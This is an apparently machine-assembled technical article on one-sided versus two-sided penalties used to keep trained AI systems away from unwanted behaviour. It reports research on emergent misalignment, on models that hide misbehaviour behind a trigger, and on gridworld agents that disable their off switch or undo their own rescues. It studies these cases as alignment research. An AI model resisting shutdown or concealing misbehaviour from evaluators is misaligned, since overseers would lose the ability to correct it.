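# One-sided and two-sided constraints in training AI systems away from unwanted behavior

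## What one-sided and two-sided constraints are

A training constraint is a penalty or limit that restricts some property of an AI model while the model learns something else. The constraint is one-sided if it acts only when the model moves toward an unwanted behavior, and two-sided if it also resists movement away from that behavior. Developers choose between the two whenever they train a model for a useful purpose and worry about what else the training will change.

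Developers usually improve a small language model's reasoning about mathematics and code by fine-tuning it, which means training an existing model further on new examples. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on worked solutions that contained nothing harmful, then measured how often the models carried out harmful requests. The rate rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, after training on 10,000 solutions. It fell from 12.67% to 5.00% in Google's Gemma 3 4B, which they trained on a larger sample from the same collection. A one-sided constraint would have opposed only the increase, while a two-sided constraint would have opposed both changes.

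Fine-tuning on bad data can do far more damage. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of questions unrelated to code 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some of these answers said that AIs should enslave humans. With the more recent GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Betley and colleagues use the term emergent misalignment for cases where training on a narrow bad task makes a model broadly harmful. The effect did not appear when users in the training examples openly asked for vulnerable code, so the researchers suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content.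 OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a model that learned to give wrong car-maintenance advice and then proposed robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Models vary widely in their susceptibility. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets and scored the change from each starting model, with 0 for no change, 1 for the worst attainable result and negative values for improvement. The models' average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, whose unusual architecture the training method may have barely reached, to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B.

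### How training moves a trait

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a loss, a number that is high when the model's outputs are far from what the developer wants. The gradient of the loss shows whether the loss rises or falls as each weight increases, and how steeply. Each training step changes the weights slightly in a direction that lowers the loss. A penalty is another term in the loss, so its gradient is added to the gradient of the original loss, and the sum determines how the weights change.

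In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's own outputs with a reward instead of supplying example answers. In this setting, researchers call the model a policy, written π, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy used as the baseline, usually made before training.

Some constraints apply to a language model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer computes from the text it receives. These numbers can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space along which a trait varies. To find one for safety, Zhu and colleagues ran 520 harmful prompts through a model twice, once with a refusal attached and once with a compliant answer, and took the average difference between the two sets of activations. The projection of activations onto a direction is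 a single signed number that measures how far they lie along it. Moving activations along a direction can change the model's behavior. When OpenAI added a vector along a "misaligned persona" direction to GPT-4o's activations, the model misbehaved. Pushing the activations of already misaligned models the opposite way reduced their misbehavior, almost completely in some and only partly in others.

For whole probability distributions the standard comparison is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

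KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes i. The result is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q generally changes it.

### Four forms of penalty

Let m be the measured quantity, a number that represents the unwanted behavior in training. It might be a probability, a cost score or a projection, and higher values mean more of the behavior. Let m₀ be the reference value from which changes in m are measured, either the starting model's score or a fixed limit that the developer picks. The weight λ sets how strongly the penalty counts relative to the rest of the loss.

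An unbounded push adds λm to the loss, so every reduction in m lowers the penalty, however low m already is. The one-sided form uses a hinge, a function that is zero on one side of a threshold and rises on the other. The two-sided form squares the distance from the reference, so it penalizes equal movements in either direction equally. A tolerance band also penalizes movement in both directions, but only beyond a margin ε around the reference.

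In this example, a trait score starts at 10% and drifts during training to either 18% or 2%. The table is in percentage points, with λ = 1 and ε = 3.

| Form | Penalty | At 18% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded push | λm | 18, pushes down | 2, still pushes down |
| One-sided hinge | λ max(m − m₀, 0) | 8, pushes down | 0, no push |
| Two-sided | λ(m − m₀)² | 64, pushes down | 64, pushes back up |
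| Tolerance band | λ max(\|m − m₀\| − ε, 0) | 5, pushes down | 5, pushes back up |

The forms differ in the right-hand column. At 2%, the two-sided penalty makes the model worse by pushing it back toward its original 10%. The hinge does nothing at either 2% or 10%, because it keeps a trait from growing but doesn't push it to shrink. A developer who finds 10% too high can set m₀ to a fixed limit of, say, 5%, and the hinge then pushes from the first step. The unbounded push needs no such limit, but this is also dangerous because it continues for as long as training does, and a projection or the logarithm of a probability, unlike a percentage, can keep falling without limit.

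The rows differ in steepness as well as in sidedness. An experiment on sidedness alone would compare the two-sided penalty with a squared hinge, λ max(m − m₀, 0)², which matches it exactly at 18% but is zero at 2%. Few published experiments make this comparison. Most of the evidence comes from methods that also differ in other ways, so conclusions about sidedness have to be inferred.

Zhu and colleagues use a true two-sided penalty. They project the change in a layer's activations since the start of training onto the safety direction, square the result, average it over a chosen set of layers, and add it to the loss with a weight of 0.5. Their projection is positive when the model moves toward refusal, which is the reverse of the convention for m. The sign doesn't affect a squared penalty, but a hinge with the wrong sign would penalize the model for becoming safer. They chose the square because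 the layers of Qwen2.5-3B had moved by large amounts in both directions, and these shifts nearly cancelled to an average of −0.013.

Setting a tolerance band requires deciding how much change is too small to matter. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) scored 213 fine-tuned models from 1 to 5 for compliance with harmful requests. They label a change of less than 0.08 from the base model's score, up or down, as "largely unchanged", and a change of 0.60 or more as substantial. They use these thresholds to sort results, but a developer could use the "largely unchanged" range as a constraint in training.

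### Reasons to leave one side free, and reasons to hold both

The argument for a one-sided constraint is that it doesn't penalize improvement. Gemma's harmful answers fell by more than half though no one was aiming for that, and a two-sided penalty on that rate would have pushed it back up. The argument is stronger when the reference itself is bad. OpenAI took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and brought its misaligned answers back to 0% with only 120 examples of secure code. A two-sided penalty tied to the misaligned model would have worked against that repair.

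A two-sided constraint can also hold back the skill the developer is training for. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *One-Way Policy Optimization for Self-Evolving LLMs*, work this out for reinforcement learning in which a KL penalty ties the policy to a reference model. Let A be the advantage of an output, meaning how much better it scored than the average attempt, and let δ be how far the policy is already ahead of the reference in the direction the reward favors, measured in log-probability. Near the reference, a symmetric penalty of weight β multiplies the reward's push by about

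1 − βδ / |A|

Once δ exceeds |A|/β, this factor is negative, and a step that should have improved the model makes it worse. With A = 1 and β = 0.5, that happens when the policy gives a correct word more than about seven times the probability the reference gives it. The proposed remedy keeps the factor positive everywhere, enlarging steps where the policy lags behind the reference and shrinking them where it leads. This still constrains gains, but it only slows them and never reverses them. The method outperformed several strong baselines, but it also periodically replaces the reference with the improved policy, and the results do not separate the effects of the two changes.

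The case for a two-sided constraint begins by doubting the assumption, made so far, that a lower m means a better model. When Zhu and colleagues trained Ministral 3 3B on the reasoning data, its rate of harmful answers fell slightly, from 34.00% to 30.67%. But its accuracy also dropped from 41.52% to 18.97% on graduate-level science questions, and from 68.47% to 35.84% on multiple-choice questions about safety. A model that has lost that much ability may give fewer harmful answers only because it is less capable overall. Lost ability may also partly explain Gemma's much larger improvement, since its score on the safety questions fell by eight points and its results in competition mathematics roughly halved.

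A single score can also miss changes in behavior. Domingues and colleagues compared the usual measure of emergent misalignment, the share of bad answers to eight standard questions, with separate scores for eight kinds of behavior. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. Models trained on insecure code averaged 0.00 on the standard questions, even though their discrimination score had worsened by 0.18. Neither a one-sided nor a two-sided constraint on the standard measure would have caught that last case, because the measure showed no problem. A two-sided constraint helps with a different fault, where m falls a long way for a bad reason.

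One such reason is overcorrection, in which the model moves so far from the unwanted behavior that it does another kind of harm, such as refusing harmless requests. Overcorrection does not always make a model safer. In *BSO* (2026), raising a safety penalty past a certain strength made a small model more evasive and its answers less harmless.

Training may also hide the unwanted behavior instead of removing it. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues in which common remedies for emergent misalignment produced models that passed standard evaluations but still misbehaved when a prompt contained the right trigger. Training that pushes a score down without limit keeps rewarding lower scores, whether the model has lost the behavior or only hidden it. A two-sided constraint removes that reward, but only where someone is measuring. Zhu and colleagues first applied their penalty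 to layers 20 to 26 of Qwen2.5-3B. Movement along the safety direction shrank to almost nothing in those layers, but it persisted in later ones and the model stayed unsafe. Safety returned to its starting level only after they widened the penalty to layers 19 to 32.

### Two questions that sound similar

The order of the arguments in a KL divergence is easy to confuse with sidedness, because researchers call the two orders "forward" and "reverse" KL. In training against a reference model, forward KL is KL(π_ref‖π) and reverse KL is KL(π‖π_ref). *TMPO* (2026) explains that forward KL becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to anything the reference might produce, so the policy has to keep covering all of the reference's outputs. Reverse KL adds no penalty for an output the policy has dropped, so the policy can concentrate on a few. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) got better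 results in mathematics with reverse KL.

Both orders of the KL penalty are still two-sided. If we treat the 10% trait as an event that either happens or does not, the penalty for a rise to 18% is 0.029 in the reverse order and 0.025 in the forward order. For a fall to 2%, it is 0.051 in the reverse order and 0.084 in the forward order. Both orders therefore penalize the improvement more than a deterioration of the same size. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related result for useful skills. If training maximizes the probability of a correct answer minus a KL penalty on the whole policy, the best policy still sometimes answers incorrectly, whichever order the penalty uses.

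Another separate choice is which quantity training can change when a penalty compares two that both depend on the model. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compares a model's response to a plain prompt with its response to the same prompt plus a flattering cue or a wrapper meant to defeat its safety training. The model's answer to the plain prompt becomes a fixed target, and training teaches the model to give that answer to the altered prompt. Programmers can get the same effect inside a loss with a stop-gradient, which treats one quantity as a constant when computing the gradient.

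Freezing one quantity in a penalty doesn't determine whether the penalty is one-sided or two-sided. Suppose a model flatters users on 18% of altered prompts (a) and 10% of plain prompts (b). If b is frozen, the squared gap (a − b)² changes only a, but it is still two-sided because it penalizes a for being above or below b. The hinge max(a − b, 0) is one-sided because it penalizes a only for being above b, but if b is not frozen, the model can bring the hinge to zero by raising its rate of flattery on plain prompts to 18%.

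## Penalty shapes, multipliers and what each does to the solution

A penalty affects training only through its gradient, so penalties with similar formulas can produce quite different models. The table compares seven penalties of weight λ in terms of x = m − m₀, the displacement of the measured quantity m from its reference value m₀. Positive x means movement toward the unwanted behavior. The squared penalties include a factor of ½ so that their gradients are simple multiples of x.

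| Form | Penalty | Gradient | Where the gradient vanishes, jumps or grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear term | λx | λ | Constant everywhere |
| Hinge | λ max(x, 0) | 0 below 0, λ above | Zero below 0, jumps at 0 |
| Squared hinge | ½λ max(x, 0)² | λ max(x, 0) | Zero up to 0, then grows without limit |
| Absolute value | λ\|x\| | −λ below 0, λ above | Jumps at 0, constant on each side |
| Square | ½λx² | λx | Zero only at 0, grows without limit both ways |
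| Tolerance band | λ max(\|x\| − ε, 0) | −λ below −ε, λ above ε | Zero inside the band, jumps at both edges |
| Log barrier | −λ log(−x) | λ/\|x\| | Grows without limit as x rises to 0, fades far below it, undefined from 0 up |

The square's gradient splits into two parts:

λx = λ max(x, 0) + λ min(x, 0)

The first part is the gradient of the squared hinge. The two-sided form adds only the second part, which is non-zero only when x is negative. *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* (2026) proves a matching identity for losses that train a classifier to score positive examples above negative ones by a chosen margin. For these losses, the square and the squared hinge differ only on pairs that already exceed the margin, where the square pulls the two scores back together. Of the five losses compared, only the squared hinge has a gradient that shrinks in proportion to how far a pair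 falls short of the margin and stays at zero once the pair meets it.

The hinge, the absolute value and the tolerance band all have corners, where the slope changes abruptly. Squaring the hinge removes its corner. *SISAL Revisited* (2021), a paper on signal processing, does this to make the objective easier to minimize, since its gradient then has no jumps. But the corner also allows a hinge to hold a model exactly at a limit, as the example below shows.

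### One task under each penalty

Suppose the task loss is ½(x − a)², so training without a penalty ends at x = a. With a = 2, the task moves the model toward the unwanted behavior, and with a = −2, it moves the model away. Every penalty below has a weight of 3, and the tolerance band has ε = 1. The solution is the point where the gradients of the task loss and the penalty sum to zero. For the squared penalty with a = 2, x − 2 + 3x = 0, so x = 0.5.

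| Penalty | x when a = 2 | Task loss | x when a = −2 | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Linear term, 3x | −1 | 4.5 | −5 | 4.5 |
| Hinge, 3 max(x, 0) | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Absolute value, 3\|x\| | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Squared hinge, ½·3 max(x, 0)² | 0.5 | 1.125 | −2 | 0 |
| Square, ½·3x² | 0.5 | 1.125 | −0.5 | 1.125 |
| Tolerance band | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Log barrier, −3 log(−x) | −1 | 4.5 | −3 | 0.5 |

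The square and the squared hinge give the same protection when a = 2. When a = −2, the square adds 1.125 to the task loss and leaves the model at −0.5 instead of −2. The hinge and the absolute value also match when a = 2, but when a = −2 the absolute value adds 2 to the task loss. Each pair differs only in sidedness, so these increases come from resisting movement away from the unwanted behavior. They are justified only if x might fall for a bad reason, such as lost ability or overcorrection. A tolerance band reduces the added loss to 0.5 by allowing some movement.

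The linear term shifts the solution down by 3 whatever the value of a. With a = −2, training on the task alone would have moved the model to a safer point, x = −2, but the linear term moves it further, to −5, at a task loss of 4.5. It stops there because this task loss rises more and more steeply away from a. If the task loss leveled off far from a, the sum would have no minimum and x would keep falling for as long as training continued.

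The log barrier also moves the solution from −2 to −3 even when the solution would satisfy the limit without it. Optimization routines therefore shrink the barrier's weight as they run. At a weight of 0.1, the two solutions are about −0.05 and −2.05, close to the ones the limit alone would give. The barrier is awkward for fine-tuning because a model that starts at x = 0 starts with an infinite penalty, so the developer has to set the limit somewhat above the starting score. Even then, a large or noisy step can carry the model past the limit, where the penalty is undefined.

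### Limits and the sign of the multiplier

A developer may prefer to state a limit and let the weight follow from it. The problem is then to minimize ½(x − a)² subject to either x ≤ 0, an inequality constraint, or x = 0, an equality constraint. The standard method adds a term νx to the task loss, where ν is the Lagrange multiplier, and looks for the value of ν at which the solution obeys the constraint. This is the linear term again, with a weight fitted to the problem. At the solution the gradients must cancel:

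x − a + ν = 0

Under the equality constraint, x is 0 in both cases. With a = 2, the multiplier is therefore 2, and the added term 2x pushes the model down to the reference. With a = −2, the multiplier is −2, and the added term −2x lowers the loss as x rises, so it rewards movement toward the unwanted behavior until the model returns to the reference.

The inequality constraint adds three conditions: x ≤ 0, ν ≥ 0 and νx = 0. With a = 2, the solution is x = 0 and ν = 2, the same as before. With a = −2, it is x = −2 and ν = 0, so the constraint has no effect.

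The condition νx = 0 is called complementary slackness. It means that the multiplier can be nonzero only when the solution is at the limit. Similarly, an airline's allowance of 20 kg makes no difference to a passenger whose suitcase weighs 12 kg. The multiplier is the rate at which task loss falls as the limit rises. With a = 2, raising the limit from 0 to 0.1 lowers the task loss from 2 to 1.805. This reduction of 0.195 is close to the multiplier times the change in the limit, 2 × 0.1 = 0.2.

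The sign rule matters in code that learns ν during training. The code raises ν while x is above the limit and lowers it while x is below. A multiplier learned this way may oscillate. For an inequality, the code must also stop ν from falling below zero. Without that step, ν becomes negative once the model has spent enough time below the limit, and the one-sided limit turns into an equality. The opposite mistake is to stop an equality's multiplier at zero, in which case the constraint no longer keeps x from falling below the limit.

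A multiplier that cannot be negative doesn't guarantee that the constraint is one-sided in behavior. Take the limit x² ≤ 1, which allows movement of up to 1 in either direction. With a = −2 the solution is x = −1 and the multiplier is 0.5, a positive number, yet the added term pushes x up toward the unwanted behavior. Limits on KL divergence work in the same way. *DisCO* (2025), a reinforcement learning method for reasoning models, sets a limit δ on the divergence of the policy from its earlier version, π_old, and applies a squared hinge of weight β to the excess. The gradient of that penalty is

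2β max(KL − δ, 0) ∇KL

where ∇KL is the gradient of the divergence. It is zero until the divergence passes δ. An ordinary KL penalty contributes β∇KL even while the policy is within the limit, and *DisCO* argues that this can harm learning. The squared hinge is one-sided in the divergence, but it acts as a tolerance band on behavior, since a policy can move away from π_old by getting better or worse.

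### How large the weight has to be

A hinge gives the same answer as the inequality constraint once its weight λ reaches the constraint's multiplier. With a = 2, a weight of 1 leaves the model at x = 1 and a weight of 1.9 leaves it at 0.1, but every weight from 2 upward gives exactly 0. Mathematicians call this an exact penalty. It works because the hinge can supply any slope between 0 and λ at its corner, so a weight of at least 2 can balance the task's pull of 2.

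The squared hinge has a slope of zero at the limit, so it can't balance the task gradient there. Its solution is x = 2/(1 + λ), which is 0.5 at a weight of 3 and 0.02 at a weight of 99. No finite weight brings it to 0. In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) prove a general version for penalties on the squared distance to a safe set and call the effect finite-penalty bias. The remaining violation equals the size of the task gradient divided by the weight. In the example with a weight of 3, the task gradient at x = 0.5 has size 1.5, so the violation is 1.5/3 = 0.5.

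A heavier squared penalty also requires smaller training steps. In the example, gradient descent is stable only if the step size is below 2/(1 + λ), so raising the weight λ from 3 to 99 lowers the limit from 0.5 to 0.02. Cao and Borrelli measured both effects on a small network that plans an object's motion toward a target near the edge of its permitted range. The best plan was known, so they could also measure how far the network's plans were from it. Each run with a penalty took 4,000 steps, and the figures are averages over three runs.

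| Weight | Episodes leaving the permitted range | Distance from the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 4.24 |
| 10 | 49% | 0.39 |
| 30 | 24% | 0.16 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.11 |
| 300 | 2% | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.19 |

Violations kept falling as the weight rose, but beyond a weight of 100 the plans grew worse because training converged more slowly. When Cao and Borrelli raised the weight from 0.1 to 10 on a harder task, driving a simulated race car, the share of episodes with a violation rose from 5.8% to 20.7% and laps slowed from 5.136 to 5.209 seconds. When they shrank the step size as the theory requires, the car never learned to drive properly. Their own method alternates an ordinary training step with several steps that only pull actions toward the nearest safe ones, and it had violations in 1.0% of episodes at a weight of 10. But it used a different optimizer for the safety steps, and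 they trace much of its gain to the safer driving data it collected, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty's shape.

Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, give formulas for a sufficient weight. They cover problems that become convex after a change of variables. To end within ε of both the limit and the best attainable loss, a hinge needs a weight of no more than

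2ν + 2

and a squared hinge, written without the factor of ½, needs no more than

(ν + 1)(ν + √(ν² + 2)) / ε

Only the second formula depends on ε. With ν = 2 and ε = 0.01, the formulas give weights of 6 for the hinge and about 1,335 for the squared hinge. Both are larger than necessary in the example, where weights of 2 and about 200 are enough.

The hinge needs less weight than the squared hinge but isn't always faster. If the task loss and the cost are smooth, a squared hinge keeps the whole objective smooth, and the number of gradient evaluations in Wolf and colleagues' analysis grows roughly as 1/ε². If the task loss and the cost have corners, the number grows as 1/ε³ with the hinge and 1/ε⁶ with the squared hinge. Their experiments used the squared hinge to train agents that explore as widely as possible while obeying a safety limit. On a small grid world, raising the weight from 0.005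 to 100 lengthened training from about 2,200 epochs to 10,000. Once the weight was large enough to enforce the limit, raising it further hardly changed how widely the final agent explored.

Even an exact penalty leaves the model right at the limit, where a small measurement error can hide a violation. *Safety Game* (2025), which selects among a language model's answers under a cap on risk, calls this "cap-hugging" and replaces the hinge with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that already adds a small penalty just below the cap. But a sigmoid flattens far above the cap, so in training its gradient would be weakest for the worst violations. Moving the threshold inside the limit is simpler. Cao and Borrelli trained their planning network to stay within 14 units of the center when the true bound was 15. In the example, starting a squared hinge of weight 3 at x = −0.67 instead of 0 moves the solution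 for a = 2 to 0 and leaves the solution for a = −2 unchanged.

### Weights and the scale of the cost

The effect of a penalty weight depends on the units of x. If a developer starts recording a trait as a fraction instead of in percentage points, every x becomes 100 times smaller. A hinge then needs 100 times the weight to have the same effect, and a squared hinge needs 10,000 times. Doubling the task loss also doubles the multiplier, and therefore the weight that a hinge needs. The size of a penalty can also depend on how many terms it has, so Zhu and colleagues average their squared penalty over the layers they constrain to keep its size comparable when they add layers.

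For language models, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, derive a weight from the scale of the reward. They train a model to earn a high reward for helpfulness, minus a hinge on its average cost, where a separate model scores each response's harmfulness between 0 and 1. If no reward exceeds R_max in size, their theorem keeps the average cost within ε of the limit whenever

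λ ≥ R_max / ε

An excess larger than ε would incur a penalty greater than the maximum possible reward, so the best policy's excess is at most ε. The proof assumes that a policy within the limit earns a reward of at least zero. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, the same argument requires twice the weight. Even though the penalty is a hinge, the required weight grows as ε shrinks because the argument uses only the range of the reward, not the multiplier. A finite multiplier, where one exists, would give a finite weight that works for every ε.

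Pandit and colleagues chose the weight by experiment rather than from the formula, comparing a weight that varied between 3 and 10 with one fixed at 30. With the varying weight, many answers to jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) remained in the unsafe region. At 30, every response was in the safe region, but many had become much less helpful.

In theory, an exact penalty shouldn't do this, since every weight above the multiplier has the same solution. But the theory describes the lowest point of the loss, and training approaches that point in steps of finite size. In the example with a = 2, if the step size is 0.1 and the model has drifted to x = 0.1, a hinge of weight 3 moves it to −0.01 in one step. A hinge of weight 30 moves it to −2.71, and the model needs nine more steps to get back above the limit, where the hinge pushes it down again. A heavy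 hinge can therefore hold a model well below its limit on average. That may be part of what happened at a weight of 30, although Pandit and colleagues attribute the loss of helpfulness to the heavy penalty on borderline responses.

Some violations remain however large the penalty weight λ is. In *A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) study the repair of pruned networks. Pruning sets many of a network's weights to zero, and repair adjusts the others to restore each layer's old output. Each unit in the repaired layers outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. A unit that is off does not affect the derivatives of the loss, however close it is to switching on, so a repair method guided by those derivatives can switch it on by accident. One such repair, solved exactly, left the language model OPT-1.3b worse at predicting text than no repair. Zhang and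 colleagues therefore add a squared hinge penalty for units that were off. They prove that the remaining violation is at most a constant divided by λ, plus the violation caused by pruning. It shrinks to zero as λ grows only if some setting of the network's remaining weights keeps every such unit off.

### Squaring the score instead of the excess

A squared hinge with a threshold other than zero is easy to code wrongly. Suppose a programmer has a penalty of 1.5x² that applies when x > 0, and wants it to begin at a threshold θ instead. Changing only the condition gives

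1.5x² if x > θ, and 0 otherwise

The correct form squares the excess over the threshold:

1.5 max(x − θ, 0)²

The two versions agree when θ = 0, so a test at that setting won't reveal the mistake. With θ = 1, the wrong version jumps from 0 to 1.5 as x crosses the threshold. If a = 2, the slope of the total loss is −1 just below the threshold and +2 just above it, so training moves the model back and forth across the threshold and the recorded loss jumps each time. The correct version settles at x = 1.25. Software that computes gradients automatically gives no warning, because it computes the slope on each side and ignores the jump between them.

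The error does more harm when the threshold is below zero, which a developer might choose to demand an improvement. With θ = −1 and x = −0.5, the wrong version has a gradient of −1.5 and pushes the model up, toward the unwanted behavior, whereas the correct gradient of +1.5 pushes it down. Code that squares the raw score m instead of its excess over m₀ makes the same mistake. For a trait with a limit of 10%, the squared penalty on a score of 10.1% should be 0.01 at a weight of 1, in percentage points, but the faulty code gives about 102.

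Zhang and colleagues use both expressions, for different purposes. When a unit switches on, the squared change in its output is z², which jumps if the threshold is above zero because the output goes straight from 0 to θ. Their penalty is max(z − θ, 0)², which rises smoothly from zero. A programmer who has confused the two can catch the error by evaluating the penalty just below and just above the threshold, where the values should be almost equal.

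## Side-effect penalties: punishing lost options only, or gained ones too

The most direct comparison of one-sided and two-sided constraints comes from research on side effects, the unintended changes that an agent makes to its surroundings while doing a task. A robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room may break a vase that stands in its way. Nobody can list every object it should leave alone, so researchers add a general penalty for changing what the agent could do afterwards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent at each step

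reward − β d(s, s′)

where s is the state the agent has reached, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures the deviation between them, and β is a weight. With a suitable weight, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through the vase, but not the large reward for making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

### Two measures of lost and gained options

Relative reachability measures how easily the agent could still get to other states. The reachability R(s; x) of a state x from s is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps on the quickest route and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. With γ = 1, the undiscounted version, reachability is 1 for every state the agent can get to and 0 for the rest. The penalty averages the losses over all states x:

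d = average of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

This is a hinge, so states that have become easier to reach add nothing.

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, looks at goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the discounted reward it could collect by taking action a in state s and then pursuing only that goal. The penalty compares the action with doing nothing, written ∅:

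Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Turner and colleagues divide this by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅) to cancel the units, then multiply the result by a weight λ. The absolute value makes the penalty two-sided.

Either measure can use either function. Suppose an action lowers the agent's attainable score on one goal from 0.8 to 0.5 and raises it on another from 0.4 to 0.8. A decrease-only penalty is 0.3, and an absolute penalty is 0.7.

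### The choice of baseline

Both penalties also depend on the baseline. The simplest choice is the starting state, but then the agent has a reason to stop changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent takes the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it, because eating it would put the starting state out of reach.

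The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing from the start. It removes the reason to interfere with the sushi, since the customer eats the dish in the baseline too. But it can cause offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own work. Suppose an agent is rewarded for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent is penalized as long as the vase is whole. After collecting the reward, it can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt to break.

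The stepwise inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is then penalized for the rescue once, when it earns the reward, and has no later penalty to avoid by undoing it. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on a belt, the comparison has to simulate some way into the future.

No baseline is right in every situation. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that doing nothing leads to a crash when a car is on a highway. They also describe a case where offsetting is desirable. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door and gets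 no credit for closing it.

### The vase and the off switch

Krakovna and colleagues tested both functions with each baseline in small gridworlds, averaging over 20 random seeds. For each combination they tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the best, so a badly chosen weight is unlikely to explain a failure. In the sushi world the choice of function made little difference. It mattered in the vase world and in a world where the agent can disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reaches its goal. These are the results with the inaction baseline:

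| Measure | Vase, decrease-only | Vase, absolute | Off switch, decrease-only | Off switch, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, discounted | Puts it back | Puts it back | Disables it | Leaves it alone |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted | Keeps it safe | Puts it back | Disables it | Leaves it alone |
| Attainable utility, discounted | Mixed | Puts it back | Disables it | Leaves it alone |

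In the vase world, the decrease-only form did better than the absolute form. An agent that has saved the vase can still reach every state it could have reached otherwise, including those with a broken vase, so the undiscounted decrease-only penalty is zero. It can also reach states with a whole vase, which are unreachable in the baseline, and the absolute form penalizes that gain. Discounting spoils this advantage because states that take more steps to reach then count as partial losses. Krakovna and colleagues say the mixed result for attainable utility probably reflects incomplete learning.

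The ranking reverses when the agent can disable its off switch. In the baseline, the agent does nothing and someone shuts it down, so it can no longer reach anything or pursue any goal. If its attainable score on some goal is 0 after shutdown and 5 after disabling the switch, then d = 0 − 5 = −5. The decrease-only penalty is max(−5, 0) = 0, and the absolute penalty is 5.

The absolute form caused offsetting only when combined with the inaction baseline. With the stepwise baseline, every penalty kept the vase safe. The off-switch result depends on what shutdown does, and it did not hold in another gridworld where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. Krakovna and colleagues had no stepwise results for the off switch.

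### Changing only the function

Turner and colleagues made that missing comparison with an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method at a time. They used five gridworlds. An agent fails Options if it pushes a crate into a corner, Damage if it bumps into a person, Correction if it disables its off switch, Offset if it puts a rescued vase back on the belt, and Interference if it blocks a pallet that is already moving toward a person.

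| Agent | Penalizes | Baseline | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Any change | Stepwise inaction | None |
| Decrease-only AUP | Losses | Stepwise inaction | Correction |
| Inaction AUP | Any change | Inaction | Offset |
| Starting-state AUP | Any change | Starting state | Correction, Interference |
| Relative reachability | Losses | Inaction | Correction, Offset |
| Ordinary agent | Nothing | None | Options, Damage, Correction |

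The agents in the top two rows differ only in whether their penalty is one-sided or two-sided. They use the same auxiliary goals, planner and weight of 0.67, and they behave differently only at the off switch. Relative reachability also fails Offset, but its inaction baseline causes that failure. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests with an absolute value and a stepwise baseline, though they did not run that version.

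To pass Correction, the agent must accept shutdown and leave the task unfinished, because it cannot reach its goal without disabling the switch. The absolute form of the penalty allows this without encouraging the agent to shut itself down. If doing nothing would leave the agent running, switching itself off is also a large change, and the penalty is as large as the one for resisting shutdown when doing nothing would lead to shutdown.

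The absolute value is not enough. A version of AUP that learned without a model of the future, and so compared each action with only one step of inaction, also failed Correction. The agent has two moves in which to disable the switch. If it waits on the first, it can still disable the switch on the second, so disabling it immediately counts as only a small change. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the one-step penalty is 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the γ of 0.996 used in their experiments.

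The two experiments gave different results for the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues' agent left the switch alone under every penalty that used this baseline, while Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it. The penalty weight, λ, may explain the difference, because Turner and colleagues' agent did leave the switch alone once λ exceeded 1, and Krakovna and colleagues tuned their weight as high as 300.

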